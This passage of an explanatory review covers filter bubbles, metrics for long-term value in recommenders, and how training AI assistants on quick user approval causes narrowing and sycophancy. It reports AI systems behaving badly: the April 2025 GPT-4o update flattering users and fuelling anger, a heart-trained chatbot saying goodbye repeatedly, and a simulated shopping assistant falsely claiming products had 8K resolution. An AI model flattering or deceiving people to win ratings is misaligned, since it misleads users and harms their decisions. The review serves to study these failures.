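People worry most about filter bubbles in political video. Many researchers have audited YouTube by recording what it recommends after a given video, but the *Systematic review* of work on its recommendations and problematic content found that most of these studies did not account for personalization. Audits that only follow recommendations also don't compare the results with what a real person would have watched.

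*Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2023) used 125 viewing histories from a large panel of Americans, 93 of them from people whose news came mostly from far-right channels. For each history, four automated accounts first watched the same 60 videos. One account then watched the next 60 that the real person had watched. The other three followed only recommendations. One chose the top video in the sidebar, one a random sidebar video and one a random homepage video.

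On average, the accounts that followed recommendations watched less partisan videos than the real person did. The difference was small for centrist viewers and grew with the number of far-right videos in the history. Each additional far-right video widened the gap by 0.002 or 0.003 on a scale with a standard deviation of 0.08, so 30 more would widen it by roughly one standard deviation. In a second experiment, accounts with far-right histories switched to moderate videos. After 30 to 40 of these, far-right videos had almost disappeared from the sidebar, but a few still appeared on the homepage after 90.

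This is good evidence that YouTube's recommendations were milder than these viewers' own choices. It is weaker evidence about what the viewers would have watched without recommendations, because the real histories include choices YouTube influenced, and a real viewer can pick the one extreme video from a mostly moderate sidebar. The study also measured partisanship, not breadth, so an account that watched only cooking videos would count as moderate. The data come from after 2019, when YouTube changed its algorithm to recommend less borderline content.

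Other audits test whether a platform favors one political side. *YouTube’s recommendation algorithm is left-leaning in the United States* is based on 360 automated accounts, and *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* reports a Republican skew. Such a lean may matter a great deal in an election, but it is different from a filter bubble.

### Asking a language model to rerank the news

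Several of the researchers behind the YouTube bots later reused the recorded sidebars to test how a language model would rank the videos. In *LLM-Assisted Reranking to Operationalize Nuanced Objectives in Recommender Systems*, Ghasemian, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026) gave each of three models summaries of ten videos a person had watched and of the 30 videos in the sidebar. The data cover 9,848 sessions from 97 people, and the main results come from the roughly 6,000 sessions with right-leaning histories.

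One prompt asked only for a ranking that matched the viewing history. Another also asked the model to broaden the range of topics and viewpoints and to demote conspiratorial or extreme political videos. The table gives the probability that a conspiratorial or extreme video ranks above one that is neither, so 0.50 means no preference:

| Ranking | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-5.6 Sol | Qwen3.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
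| YouTube's own order | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Match the history | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| Match, broaden and demote | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.29 |

With the first prompt, videos that matched the viewer's politics also outranked other videos 59% to 71% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50% in YouTube's order. The top ten became less ideologically varied. The prompt did not ask for partisan videos, and a simple ranking by text similarity had much the same effect. The narrowing therefore seems to come from matching videos closely to people's histories, with or without a language model.

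GPT-5.6 Sol was the exception on extreme videos, but the researchers could not observe why. In a separate test that openly asked for partisan rankings, it declined 590 of 600 requests, so a similar safeguard may have affected its results on extreme videos.

With all three models, the longer prompt moved extreme videos lower than YouTube had ranked them. It lost most of the first prompt's improvement in relevance, but its rankings were still about as relevant as YouTube's or slightly more so. Ideological variety only returned to about YouTube's level, even though the prompt asked for more. These rankings were not tested on viewers. The results also rely on GPT-4o-mini to label the videos, and human judges disagreed with 38% of the videos it flagged as conspiratorial or extreme.

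### From watching to believing

*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) used four experiments with 8,883 participants to test whether slanted recommendations change opinions. The researchers built a site that looked like YouTube and filled it with real videos about gun control or the minimum wage. In three of the experiments, participants watched an opening video and then chose up to four more. After each video, one group saw three recommendations from the same side as that video and one from the other, while a second group saw two from each.

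The slanted recommendations changed what people watched. Liberals chose liberal videos 6 percentage points more often than with balanced recommendations, and conservatives chose conservative videos 12 points more often. Opinions, measured on a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative), hardly moved. The exceptions were in one of the minimum-wage experiments, where conservatives moved 0.03 to the right and moderates who had started with a conservative video moved 0.05. The experiments were large enough to reliably detect effects of 0.02 to 0.04. A shift of 0.04 would result if 16% of people moved one step on every five-point question.

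However, the treatment was weaker than it sounds. Over four choices, a difference of 6 to 12 points is only a quarter to a half of one video per person. The slant always followed the latest video, so choosing one video from the other side reversed it. Someone who started with a liberal video and then clicked at random would have a 75% chance of picking another liberal video next, then 63%, 56% and 53%. That averages 62%, compared with 50% for balanced recommendations.

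In the fourth experiment, participants could not choose what to watch. They saw a fixed series of minimum-wage videos that either stayed equally extreme or became more extreme. The escalation had no detectable effect, but moderates' views shifted modestly depending on which side's videos they saw. One-sided videos can evidently persuade people who have no firm view, at least briefly. Participants in the first three experiments watched for an average of 23 minutes, and Liu and colleagues stress that they cannot rule out effects from months or years of exposure, or on a small, susceptible group.

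The evidence for Pariser's thesis is therefore strongest on what systems show people, and even there the result depends on how the system ranks items. People's consumption does narrow over time, but some of that happens without recommendations, so narrowing alone doesn't show that the recommender caused it. Short experiments give little support to the claim about beliefs, and testing it properly would require randomly assigning people to different recommenders for years.

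## How platforms tried to measure long-term value

Platforms rarely run experiments for years, so they look for early signs that a change will serve users well, but these signs can mislead. When a bug made Microsoft's search engine, Bing, show very poor results to some users in an experiment, queries per user rose by over 10% and revenue per user by over 30%. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng et al., 2012) explains that people had to search again to find what they wanted, and clicked on more ads because the ordinary results were so bad. Because Bing's long-term goals included a larger share of all searches and more revenue per search, a team might have judged the experiment by queries and revenue, and would then have kept the bug.

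The Microsoft researchers broke the monthly number of queries into three factors:

$$\text{queries} = \text{users} \times \frac{\text{sessions}}{\text{user}} \times \frac{\text{queries}}{\text{session}}$$

In Bing's experiments, a session starts with a query and ends after 30 minutes without activity. The experimenters decide how many users are in each group, so the number of users can't show which version is better. More queries per session may mean that people are struggling, and fewer may mean that they have given up. The researchers therefore made sessions per user a key part of Bing's measure of success, since satisfied people come back. Suppose users normally have ten sessions a month with two queries each, and worse results lead to nine sessions with 2.5 queries each. Monthly queries per user rise from 20 to 22.5, but sessions fall by 10%.

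Bing later made its results worse on purpose, as an experiment. Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating for the Long Term*, report that users put more effort into refining their queries, but gradually lost confidence and came back less often. Counting sessions has a drawback, because most changes hardly affect them. Kohavi, in *seven rules of thumb for web site experimenters*, describes the effects of thousands of Bing experiments as a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 0.25%, which implies that about 95% of experiments would change sessions per user by less than half a percent.

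### How often short tests mislead

Sigerson and colleagues drew on a workshop with experts from 15 platforms and four universities. Their standard problem was to predict how a change in ranking would affect daily users six months later from seven days of clicks, comments and visits. (They note that developers who adjust a chatbot may face a similar problem.) Most participants thought that effects rarely change from positive to negative or the reverse. At Netflix, for example, decisions made after two weeks would have matched those made after two months in 95% of 200 tests. But the workshop also identified exceptions, and several involved the quality of what users see:

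| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook removed some quality signals, such as penalties for clickbait | Higher activity after one month | Lower activity after two years |
| Facebook sent only relevant notifications | Less time spent at first | More time spent after a year |
| YouTube demoted "trashy" and tabloid-style videos | Watch time down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time up after three months |

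The Netflix comparison would miss a reversal that takes a year. Companies also tend to stop tests early when the first results are very good or very bad, so they seldom learn what would have happened next. Sigerson and colleagues acknowledge that systematic evidence is scarce.

### What Twitter users said they wanted

A platform could instead ask people what they want to see. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared users' answers with the choices of Twitter's ranking algorithm, which predicted engagement. The 806 participants installed a browser extension in February 2023 that collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown them. The researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts each person followed. Participants then read the tweets in random order and said whether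 they wanted to see more like each one.

Participants liked the algorithm's selection slightly more than the chronological feed overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they liked its political tweets less, by 0.18 standard deviations. The algorithm's selection was also angrier and more hostile to readers' political opponents, and it made readers feel worse about them. Twitter's own experiments had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site. Engagement was therefore a reasonable guide to what people wanted in general, but not to which political tweets they wanted.

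The researchers then simulated a feed based on people's answers. They scored each tweet 1 for "yes", 0 for "indifferent" and −1 for "no", and kept the ten highest-scoring of each person's twenty or so tweets, breaking ties at random. This feed was happier, less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's, but it became less partisan almost entirely by dropping tweets from the other political side. It contained less hostility towards the reader's own side but about as much towards the other. When the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, they greatly reduced hostility without showing people more from their own side.

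Nobody used the simulated feed, and the algorithm had picked about half of its candidate tweets. With more candidates, the feed might have included civil tweets from the other side that readers welcomed. It also relied on each person's actual answers, which a platform would usually have to predict.

Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) describes a later experiment that did change what people saw. Researchers randomly assigned 2,000 users of the social network Bluesky to one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 US election. One ranked posts by predicted engagement, one was chronological, and one demoted toxic posts and extremely frequent posters. After the election, users of the third feed reported enjoying Bluesky more than users of the engagement feed did. This suggests that a platform can reduce toxic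 content without making its feed less enjoyable, though the result may not hold elsewhere because Bluesky's users lean left.

### Surveys extended by prediction

Platforms can survey users about only a few of the items they see, so they train models to predict the missing answers and include the predictions in the ranking score. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports that five of the seven platforms at an earlier workshop said they used such surveys. One platform said its predictions typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with real answers. If predictions and answers both follow bell curves, the model will pick the item the user prefers from a random pair 56% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. The predictions are a weak signal about any one item, but they may still help when a system ranks hundreds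 of items.

Li, He and colleagues (2026) report in *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* that the video app Kuaishou asks "Are you satisfied with this video?" on about 0.5% of views, and users respond less than 2% of the time. So a billion views produce fewer than 100,000 answers.

In ordinary training, the large volume of data on clicks and watch time would outweigh these answers, so the engineers added a separate part of the model that learns only from the survey. It compares a video that satisfied the user with one that did not, using the same formula as the reward models in preference tuning. Another training step, adapted from a method for tuning language models, pushes the main ranking model to favour the satisfying video. In a seven-day A/B test in two parts of the app, the survey's satisfaction measure rose by 0.9% and 0.5%,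 and watch time rose by about 0.5% in both.

The engineers checked the survey by showing that users who said they were satisfied with a video also tended to engage more with it. This suggests that the answers aren't random, but a survey is most useful where its answers differ from what behaviour would suggest. The app shows the survey only after someone has watched for seven seconds or reached the halfway point, so it provides little information about videos people skip immediately. Because it asks about individual videos, it can also miss the regret of someone who was satisfied with each of fifty videos but wishes they had spent the evening differently.

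Partnership on AI's *Beyond Engagement* adds that some kinds of people are more likely to respond to surveys than others, and that people who get too many surveys stop answering them. It suggests paying a panel of users to answer regularly, which would also show how their opinions change as the system adjusts.

### Early behaviour as a surrogate

Another approach is to find early behaviour that predicts later visits and use it as a surrogate for the long-term result. In *Surrogate for Long-Term User Experience in Recommender Systems*, Wang, Sharma and colleagues (2022) followed two million occasional visitors to a Google platform. Only 2.3% had become frequent visitors five months later, so waiting for that outcome would have given the recommender little to learn from.

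The researchers measured each person's behaviour over the first four weeks, including the variety of topics they watched, repeat viewing and the time between visits to the home page. They then trained a model to predict who would become a frequent visitor. Given one person who became a frequent visitor and one who did not, the model identified the frequent visitor 69% of the time. When they trained it separately on groups with similar initial activity, it was right only 57% to 63% of the time. The most consistent predictors were the time between home page visits and the variety of topics people watched, measured by Shannon entropy.

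The researchers turned both predictors into rewards for the recommender. For topics, they multiplied the original reward *R*<sub>0</sub> for an item by a factor that depends on how the item changes the entropy *H* of the user's last two weeks of viewing:

$$R = R_0 \exp\left[5\left(H_{\text{with item}} - H_{\text{without item}}\right)\right]$$

Suppose someone has watched five cooking videos and five football videos. If the next one is about astronomy, the entropy of the topics they have watched rises from 0.69 to 0.93, and the recommender gets 3.3 times the original reward. If it is another cooking video, the recommender gets 0.98 times the original. The other, simpler reward was 11 times the original if the user returned to the home page within a set time and watched something substantial.

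In live tests, both rewards increased visits. With the topic reward, the gains in visits and enjoyment grew during the experiment, though the researchers show these gains only in charts. These tests are better evidence than the predictions, which may partly reflect differences between users, as may the link between varied listening and retention at Spotify.

The choice of diversity measure also mattered. People who became frequent visitors watched more topics but increasingly concentrated on their favourites. By two of the researchers' other measures, their viewing became less diverse. A team that looked only at those two measures might have rewarded narrower viewing.

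A surrogate can also stop working once a team tries to increase it. Sigerson and colleagues give the example of a platform where people who are active on day 7 also tend to be active on day 60. The platform then starts sending everyone a notification every seven days. Suppose 60% of people who are active on day 7 are active on day 60, compared with 20% of everyone else. If notifications raise day-7 activity by ten percentage points, the old pattern predicts a four-point gain on day 60. But if the extra visitors only open the app to clear the notification, there may be no gain.

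Platforms often combine several early measures into a surrogate index, a prediction of the long-term result. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023) explains the main assumption, that the early measures capture every way a change affects the long-term result. The notification example violates this assumption because a count of visits doesn't capture annoyance. Workshop participants preferred to build surrogates from past long experiments, but few platforms have run enough of these. Participants also found that elaborate indexes often did no better than the early value of the metric they cared about.

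### Rewarding return visits at Pinterest

Pinterest chose a surrogate closer to what people use the site for. Users save pictures and links to their profiles, and may come back later to look at them. Jiang, Ordorica and colleagues (2025), in *Save, Revisit, Retain*, trained the ranking model for related items to predict whether a user would save an item and then revisit it. They counted a revisit if the user opened the saved item within about a week or saw it again in their profile on the same day. The model adds this probability to its score for each item:

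$$\text{score} = \sum_i u_i\, p_i + u_{\text{revisit}}\; p_{\text{save and revisit}}$$

Here *p<sub>i</sub>* is the predicted probability of an action such as a click or a save, and *u<sub>i</sub>* is its weight. The engineers gave revisits 1.27 times the weight of saves. For example, 5% of users might save a recipe and a fifth of them return to it, while 4% might save a picture of a house and three-fifths of them return. The recipe ranks first if only saves count, but when revisits are included and saves have a weight of 1, the recipe scores 0.063 and the house 0.070.

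Pinterest tested the new model for two months in 2025, with about 12 million users in each group:

| Measure, per user | Change |
|---|---|
| Saved items opened within a week | +1.18% |
| Total time spent | +0.39% |
| Active users | +0.10% |

The model changed only the related items, so an increase in activity across the whole site is notable. But the model also received new data on how often people had revisited each item, and the test can't separate the effect of that data from the effect of the new goal.

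The new goal favours some subjects over others. Users saved more items about beauty, architecture and entertainment, and fewer about finance and health. Someone who reads a saved exercise plan once and follows it for a year gives the system less evidence of value than someone who keeps looking at pictures of houses. Very active users also save more, so the model learns mostly from them. Jiang and colleagues suggest counting indirect signs of continued interest, such as viewing similar items in later sessions.

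### Choosing a reward at Netflix

For a subscription service, the obvious long-term measure is whether people keep paying. *The Netflix Recommender System* (Gomez-Uribe and Hunt, 2015) describes using A/B tests to improve retention and medium-term engagement. But *Measuring the Business Value of Recommender Systems* (Jannach and Jugovac, 2019) notes that it is hard to attribute a change in retention to a change in the algorithm, because few subscribers leave in any month. If 2% normally cancel each month, for example, a test would need about 300,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 1.9%.

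*Recommending for Long-Term Member Satisfaction at Netflix* (Pan, Tang and colleagues, 2024) describes training the recommender on proxy rewards. It treats recommendation as a contextual bandit problem, where the simplest reward is a click or a play. The engineers then adjust the reward to reflect what the member does next, and keep refining it. A designer might, for instance, give one point for starting a series, add two for finishing it and subtract three for a bad rating. A series that someone abandons after ten minutes then scores lower than one they finish and like, although both began with a play. But the designer has to guess what each action means, and can get it wrong. People may finish a mediocre series because they want to know the ending, or stop halfway through an excellent documentary because they have learned what they wanted.

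Spotify has tried to model long-term value more directly. Maystre, Russo and Zhao (2023) built a podcast recommender that optimizes listening over months, and report in *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term* that it substantially improved long-term results in A/B tests.

*Hesitation and Tolerance in Recommender Systems* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tried to remove misleading signals from the training data. The researchers' surveys found that people often click on something, realize they don't want it and continue for a while anyway. On a large video platform, next-day retention rose by up to 0.67% when the researchers stopped treating signs of this, such as shallow viewing, as ordinary interest. Behaviour can also mislead because users act strategically, for example by ignoring tempting content to train the system.

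Retention is still an imperfect goal, because people may return out of habit or compulsion, or because they have no good alternative. Allcott and colleagues (2020) paid people to deactivate Facebook for four weeks, which would register as a loss on a retention metric, and found slight improvements in their well-being.

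## Immediate approval and later value in AI assistants

Companies that run AI assistants also collect quick reactions, such as a thumbs-up or a heart, which users can give within seconds of reading an answer and usually before acting on it. A developer that trains on these reactions risks repeating the mistake recommender teams made with clicks. Evidence from OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic suggests this has already happened, though it is less clear how much harm it did.

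### An update that users liked

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out a new version of GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT. The new version was noticeably sycophantic, meaning that its answers pleased users at the expense of truth or usefulness. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

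OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, including whether answers are correct, safe and liked. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users, along with fresher data and changes to the use of memory. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company thought user ratings had probably amplified the shift because they sometimes favour agreeable answers.

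Changes that seem harmless when tested separately could add up to a problem. Suppose the main signal scores a frank answer 0.4 points above a flattering one, and each of three changes adds 0.15 to the flattering answer's score. The frank answer still scores higher with any one or two of the changes, but with all three, the flattering answer scores higher by 0.05.

Before the launch, OpenAI's offline evaluations generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the model in an A/B test seemed to like it. OpenAI's A/B tests look at thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, so the test relied partly on the same reaction that the new training signal rewarded. This made it a poor check on that signal. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI had no specific launch test for sycophancy.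 The company decided to trust the users' reactions and launched the model.

OpenAI changed GPT‑4o's standing instructions late on Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version of the model the next day. It promised to test for sycophancy before future launches, give hands-on testing more weight, and consider an early trial for volunteers. It also committed to blocking a launch over behaviour problems even when A/B tests look good. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction.

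Neither statement gives figures for the ratings or the sycophancy, so outsiders can't tell how much the thumbs signal contributed to it. An experiment at Meta isolated a similar signal.

### Training on hearts

Users of the Meta AI chatbot can press and hold an answer to give it a heart, but they do this for only about 0.1% of answers. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) chose hearts as a training signal partly because people who gave more of them were more likely to stay. If a person's heart ratio on the first day was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that they were still active in the second week were 8% higher, compared with 5% for thumbs-up. The researchers adjusted for how much people had used the chatbot on the first day, but the link may exist only because cheerful people are more likely both to give hearts and to come back.

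The team trained a reward model to predict hearts, and it worked well. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts that Meta saw in live tests. The researchers then trained three versions of the chatbot that differed only in the weight on predicted hearts. The weights on helpfulness and safety stayed at 0.7 and 0.3. Each version answered at least a million prompts from randomly assigned users:

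| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Hearts received | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | – | −4% | −16% |
| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The helpfulness scores come from a separate reward model trained on expert judgements. Safety scores also fell, by similar amounts in the two versions trained on hearts.

The farewells appeared because people often give a heart when they end a conversation. In the training data, answers containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average answer to get a heart. The aggressive version sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a user whose messages were unclear. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

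The farewells themselves probably led to few hearts. Even if each one doubled an answer's chance of a heart, the extra farewells would account for only about 2 of the 28 percentage points. The researchers attribute most of the change to a more cheerful tone, and the largest gains were in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. Some of those users may have been better off with a warmer chatbot, but the fall in the helpfulness score suggests that others got worse answers, which a count of hearts would not show.

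The retention figures are not very reassuring either. A 28% increase in hearts means 0.128% of answers received one instead of 0.1%. If the heart ratio is the share of answers with a heart, this increase would raise the odds of staying by only about 0.02%, even if hearts caused people to stay. Han and colleagues leave training on retention itself to future work.

Another Meta team chose not to train directly on such signals. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a model that plays characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team found that users often give a thumbs-up to the final answer but not to the clarifying question that came before it, so a model trained on thumbs would learn to write at length instead of asking. Users also tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when flattery is common. The team therefore used predicted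 reactions only to help choose among candidate answers for the training data, much as YouTube used its second language model to select among proposed interests.

The team's main reward model, trained on annotators' preferences, caused a different problem in version 12. On user traffic, it preferred the new version's answers 70.7% of the time, well above the usual 50% to 65%, yet engagement per active user fell by 2.9% in a seven-day A/B test. The reward model had wrongly predicted what people would like. A more accurate reward model would not have solved the problem with hearts, because that prediction was right and people did give more of them. The character team now tries to keep the win rate below 65%, which guards against wrong predictions but not against the problem with hearts. The team still aims for engagement and judges its models by seven-day tests.

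### Approval of advice that may do harm

Anthropic's assistant, Claude, offers evidence from ordinary use. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for conversations that could leave people with false beliefs, with value judgements that are not their own, or with actions that don't fit their values. The researchers call this disempowerment potential. A language model graded each conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe on three scales:

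| Scale | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | Claude validates a questionable belief | Claude confirms a delusion or invents information |
| Value-judgement distortion | The user regularly asks Claude what is right or wrong | The user systematically hands over moral judgement |
| Action distortion | The user regularly hands over some significant decisions | The user hands over many decisions in different areas of life |

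In 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025, the most common kind of severe potential was for reality distortion, which appeared in about one conversation in 1,300 (0.076%). Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in roughly 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and under 1% of those about software development.

The approval data came from a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. On all three scales, conversations with moderate or severe potential received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. The pattern was consistent across topics, so more generous ratings of personal conversations do not fully explain it.

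The potential for harm does not always lead to harm. Someone who asks for the exact wording of a difficult message, for example, may get just what they need. The researchers therefore also looked for signs of actual harm, such as a user coming back to say "it wasn't me" after sending a message that Claude had drafted. Ratings were well below average when users showed signs of having acted against their values or adopted judgements that were not their own, but above average when users had come to believe something false. A user who has adopted a conspiracy theory may be grateful for the help, unlike one who regrets a message and knows that something went wrong.

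Even the low ratings are weak evidence that a company can detect harm from thumbs-down ratings. The researchers counted expressions of regret as signs of harm, so they partly selected for unhappy users. Someone who regretted the advice but never returned to the conversation would not appear among these cases.

The grading is also fairly coarse. More than 95% of the language model's grades were within one level of a human's, but by that standard, grading a mild case as moderate counts as agreement, and the comparison of ratings depends on the boundary between mild and moderate. The study does not show how the same people would have rated a franker answer.

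Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model (also called a reward model) that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts that invited disempowering answers, generated 32 answers to each, and used the preference model to pick the best. Selecting more strongly for high scores barely changed the share of disempowering answers. Optimising for the preference model was therefore safer than optimising for raw thumbs ratings appears to be, but it did little to prevent disempowering answers.

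A randomized study avoids some of these difficulties. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) assigned 1,364 Americans to an assistant that affirmed their views, one that stayed neutral, one that challenged them, or no assistant. Those with an assistant discussed personal matters with it every other day for three weeks. People found the affirming assistant more helpful and understanding than the neutral one, and they felt more understood over time. But they were less satisfied with their real-world social interactions, at 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70.

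This difference is small, and the researchers had planned the measure as exploratory. They found no significant change in how much time people spent with others. Still, a company that asked users only about its assistant would have seen good ratings throughout the three weeks. In a separate test, 500 people tried all three styles without labels, and 54.6% chose to continue with the affirming one.

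### Asking again after the outcome

One remedy is to ask for the rating after people know how the advice turned out. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tests this with a shopping assistant. A language model plays a customer who wants a product with a particular feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, and has to ask the assistant which products have it. In ordinary preference tuning, the simulated customer rates the conversation as soon as it ends. In RLHS, the customer learns whether the purchase has the feature before giving a rating.

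With immediate ratings, satisfaction rose during training while the real value of the purchases fell. In one example, the assistant falsely claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution. With later ratings, a false claim can still produce a sale, but the customer discovers the truth and gives a low rating. Describing the product more favourably cannot improve the outcome, which depends on the product's actual features.

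The researchers then recruited 200 people to shop with assistants trained in the two ways:

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on later ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (out of 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Actual value of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The value is 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying a product without the feature. Otherwise it is the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so someone who pays $1,000 when the cheapest suitable television costs $800 scores 0.8. The regret rate is based on whether buyers chose to return the product. A company that compared only the immediate ratings would have found almost no difference between the assistants, with the worse one slightly ahead.

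Shopping for one feature is an easy case for later ratings, because the participants learned the outcome within the same session and a table of product features showed who was right. Career advice may take years to prove good or bad, and many other things will affect the result. Later ratings also fail if the person never discovers the error, as with the Claude users who had adopted false beliefs.

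If an outcome can be measured, training on it instead of on ratings would avoid that problem. *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (2026) does this with simulated businesses. The researchers continue a business from the same morning in four different ways, with the same random events each time, so differences in the results come from the decisions and not luck. This comparison isn't possible with real users, because nobody can rerun their lives from an earlier point.

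These studies compare training targets or styles of answer, and do not show that more varied answers would have helped. If an assistant trained on immediate ratings had offered three differently worded assurances that a television had 8K resolution, the customer would still have bought the wrong one. OpenAI solved its problem by restoring an earlier model, which does not show whether a more varied version of the sycophantic model would have been better. Preference tuning can also narrow a model's answers, which is a separate problem.

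### What the companies say they want

OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025) says the company cares more about whether people accomplish what they came for than about time spent or clicks. It says OpenAI is improving how it measures long-term usefulness and has introduced reminders to take a break during long sessions. But the company also tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, which it takes as a sign that ChatGPT is useful.

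Return visits are an ambiguous sign of an assistant's value, as they are of a recommender's. Someone who gets good help with a tax form may not need more for a year. Using an assistant may also change what people want later. In two experiments in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), people who shared their feelings with an AI became more likely to choose an AI over a human the next time. Because these choices came immediately afterwards, the researchers then ran a month-long experiment with OpenAI to study the effects of daily use. If such shifts last, frequent visits could partly reflect a preference that the assistant created.

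Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) sets out how the company wants Claude to behave, which includes weighing a user's long-term flourishing as well as their immediate interests. Under it, reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, but the case is different if they have said they want to improve. Anthropic wants Claude to be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is. This aim is more demanding than getting users to return, and much harder to measure.

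Publishing an aim does not guarantee that training will follow it. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as the company's formal framework for model behaviour. An earlier version of the Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy when OpenAI launched the April 2025 update, but the company had no launch test for whether the model complied.

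## Output diversity after preference tuning, and recommender methods applied to it

Preference tuning can make a model's answers more alike even if the reward model predicts people's judgements perfectly. A language model draws each answer at random, so it could give many different answers to the same prompt. The usual training objective works against this variety because it scores each answer alone, much as a recommender that ranks items for accuracy scores each item alone.

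### Why training on a reward narrows the answers

Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses*, give the usual objective. Training looks for the version of the model, π, that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(y)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Here *r(y)* is the reward for answer *y*, and π<sub>ref</sub> is the model before this training. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which Steck used to measure miscalibration. The KL term penalizes the model for moving away from its original probabilities, and β sets the strength of the penalty.

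At the optimum, $r(y) - \beta \log(\pi(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y))$ has to be equal for all answers. Otherwise, moving a little probability from an answer where it is low to one where it is high would improve the total. It follows that

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Suppose two answers were equally likely before training, and the reward model scores one of them one point higher. Under the reward model's formula, people prefer that answer 73% of the time. At β = 1, the trained model also gives it 73% of the time, so its answers match the split in opinion, like a calibrated list. At β = 0.5, the odds in favor of the higher-scoring answer are about 7 to 1. At β = 0.1, they are about 22,000 to 1, and the model almost never gives the answer that people prefer 27% of the time.

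The reward doesn't depend on what else the model tends to say, so the model gets the same reward for recommending Tokyo the hundredth time as the first. Training usually stops short of the optimum, so the formula predicts the direction of the change better than its size. The YouTube model that kept suggesting "cat" and "BTS" moved far in that direction.

If two answers get the same reward, their relative odds don't change, but raters may not reward equally good answers equally. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) attributes much of the narrowing to typicality bias, raters' tendency to favour familiar text. According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), this bias appears even among answers matched on correctness, so a reward model that predicted raters perfectly would still have this bias.

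A slight bias toward familiar-sounding answers can have a large effect. Suppose two answers are equally good, but one was twice as likely before training and gets an extra 0.14 points for sounding familiar. At β = 0.1, training multiplies its odds by about four, from 2:1 to about 8:1. The MovieLens and online studies of unfamiliar films found a similar preference for the familiar, and a recommender trained on those judgements would have learned to show well-known films.

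### How alike the answers are

In *NoveltyBench*, Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025) tested 20 models on 1,100 prompts that invite different answers, such as "Tell me a riddle." They sampled ten answers to each prompt and counted two answers as different only if someone who had seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other, so a story retold with new character names did not count as different. They sorted the answers with a classifier trained on their own judgements, which matched those judgements on 79% of test pairs.

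They also combined variety with quality, using a measure adapted from search engines. It assumes that after each answer, the user asks for another with probability *p*, set at 0.8:

$$\text{utility} = \frac{1-p}{1-p^{k}} \sum_{i=1}^{k} p^{\,i-1} u_i$$

Here *k* is the number of answers, and *u<sub>i</sub>* is the quality of answer *i* on a scale from 1 to 10, or 0 if it repeats an earlier one. Ten different perfect answers score 10, and one perfect answer repeated ten times scores 2.2.

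| Model | Different answers out of 10 | Utility |
|---|---|---|
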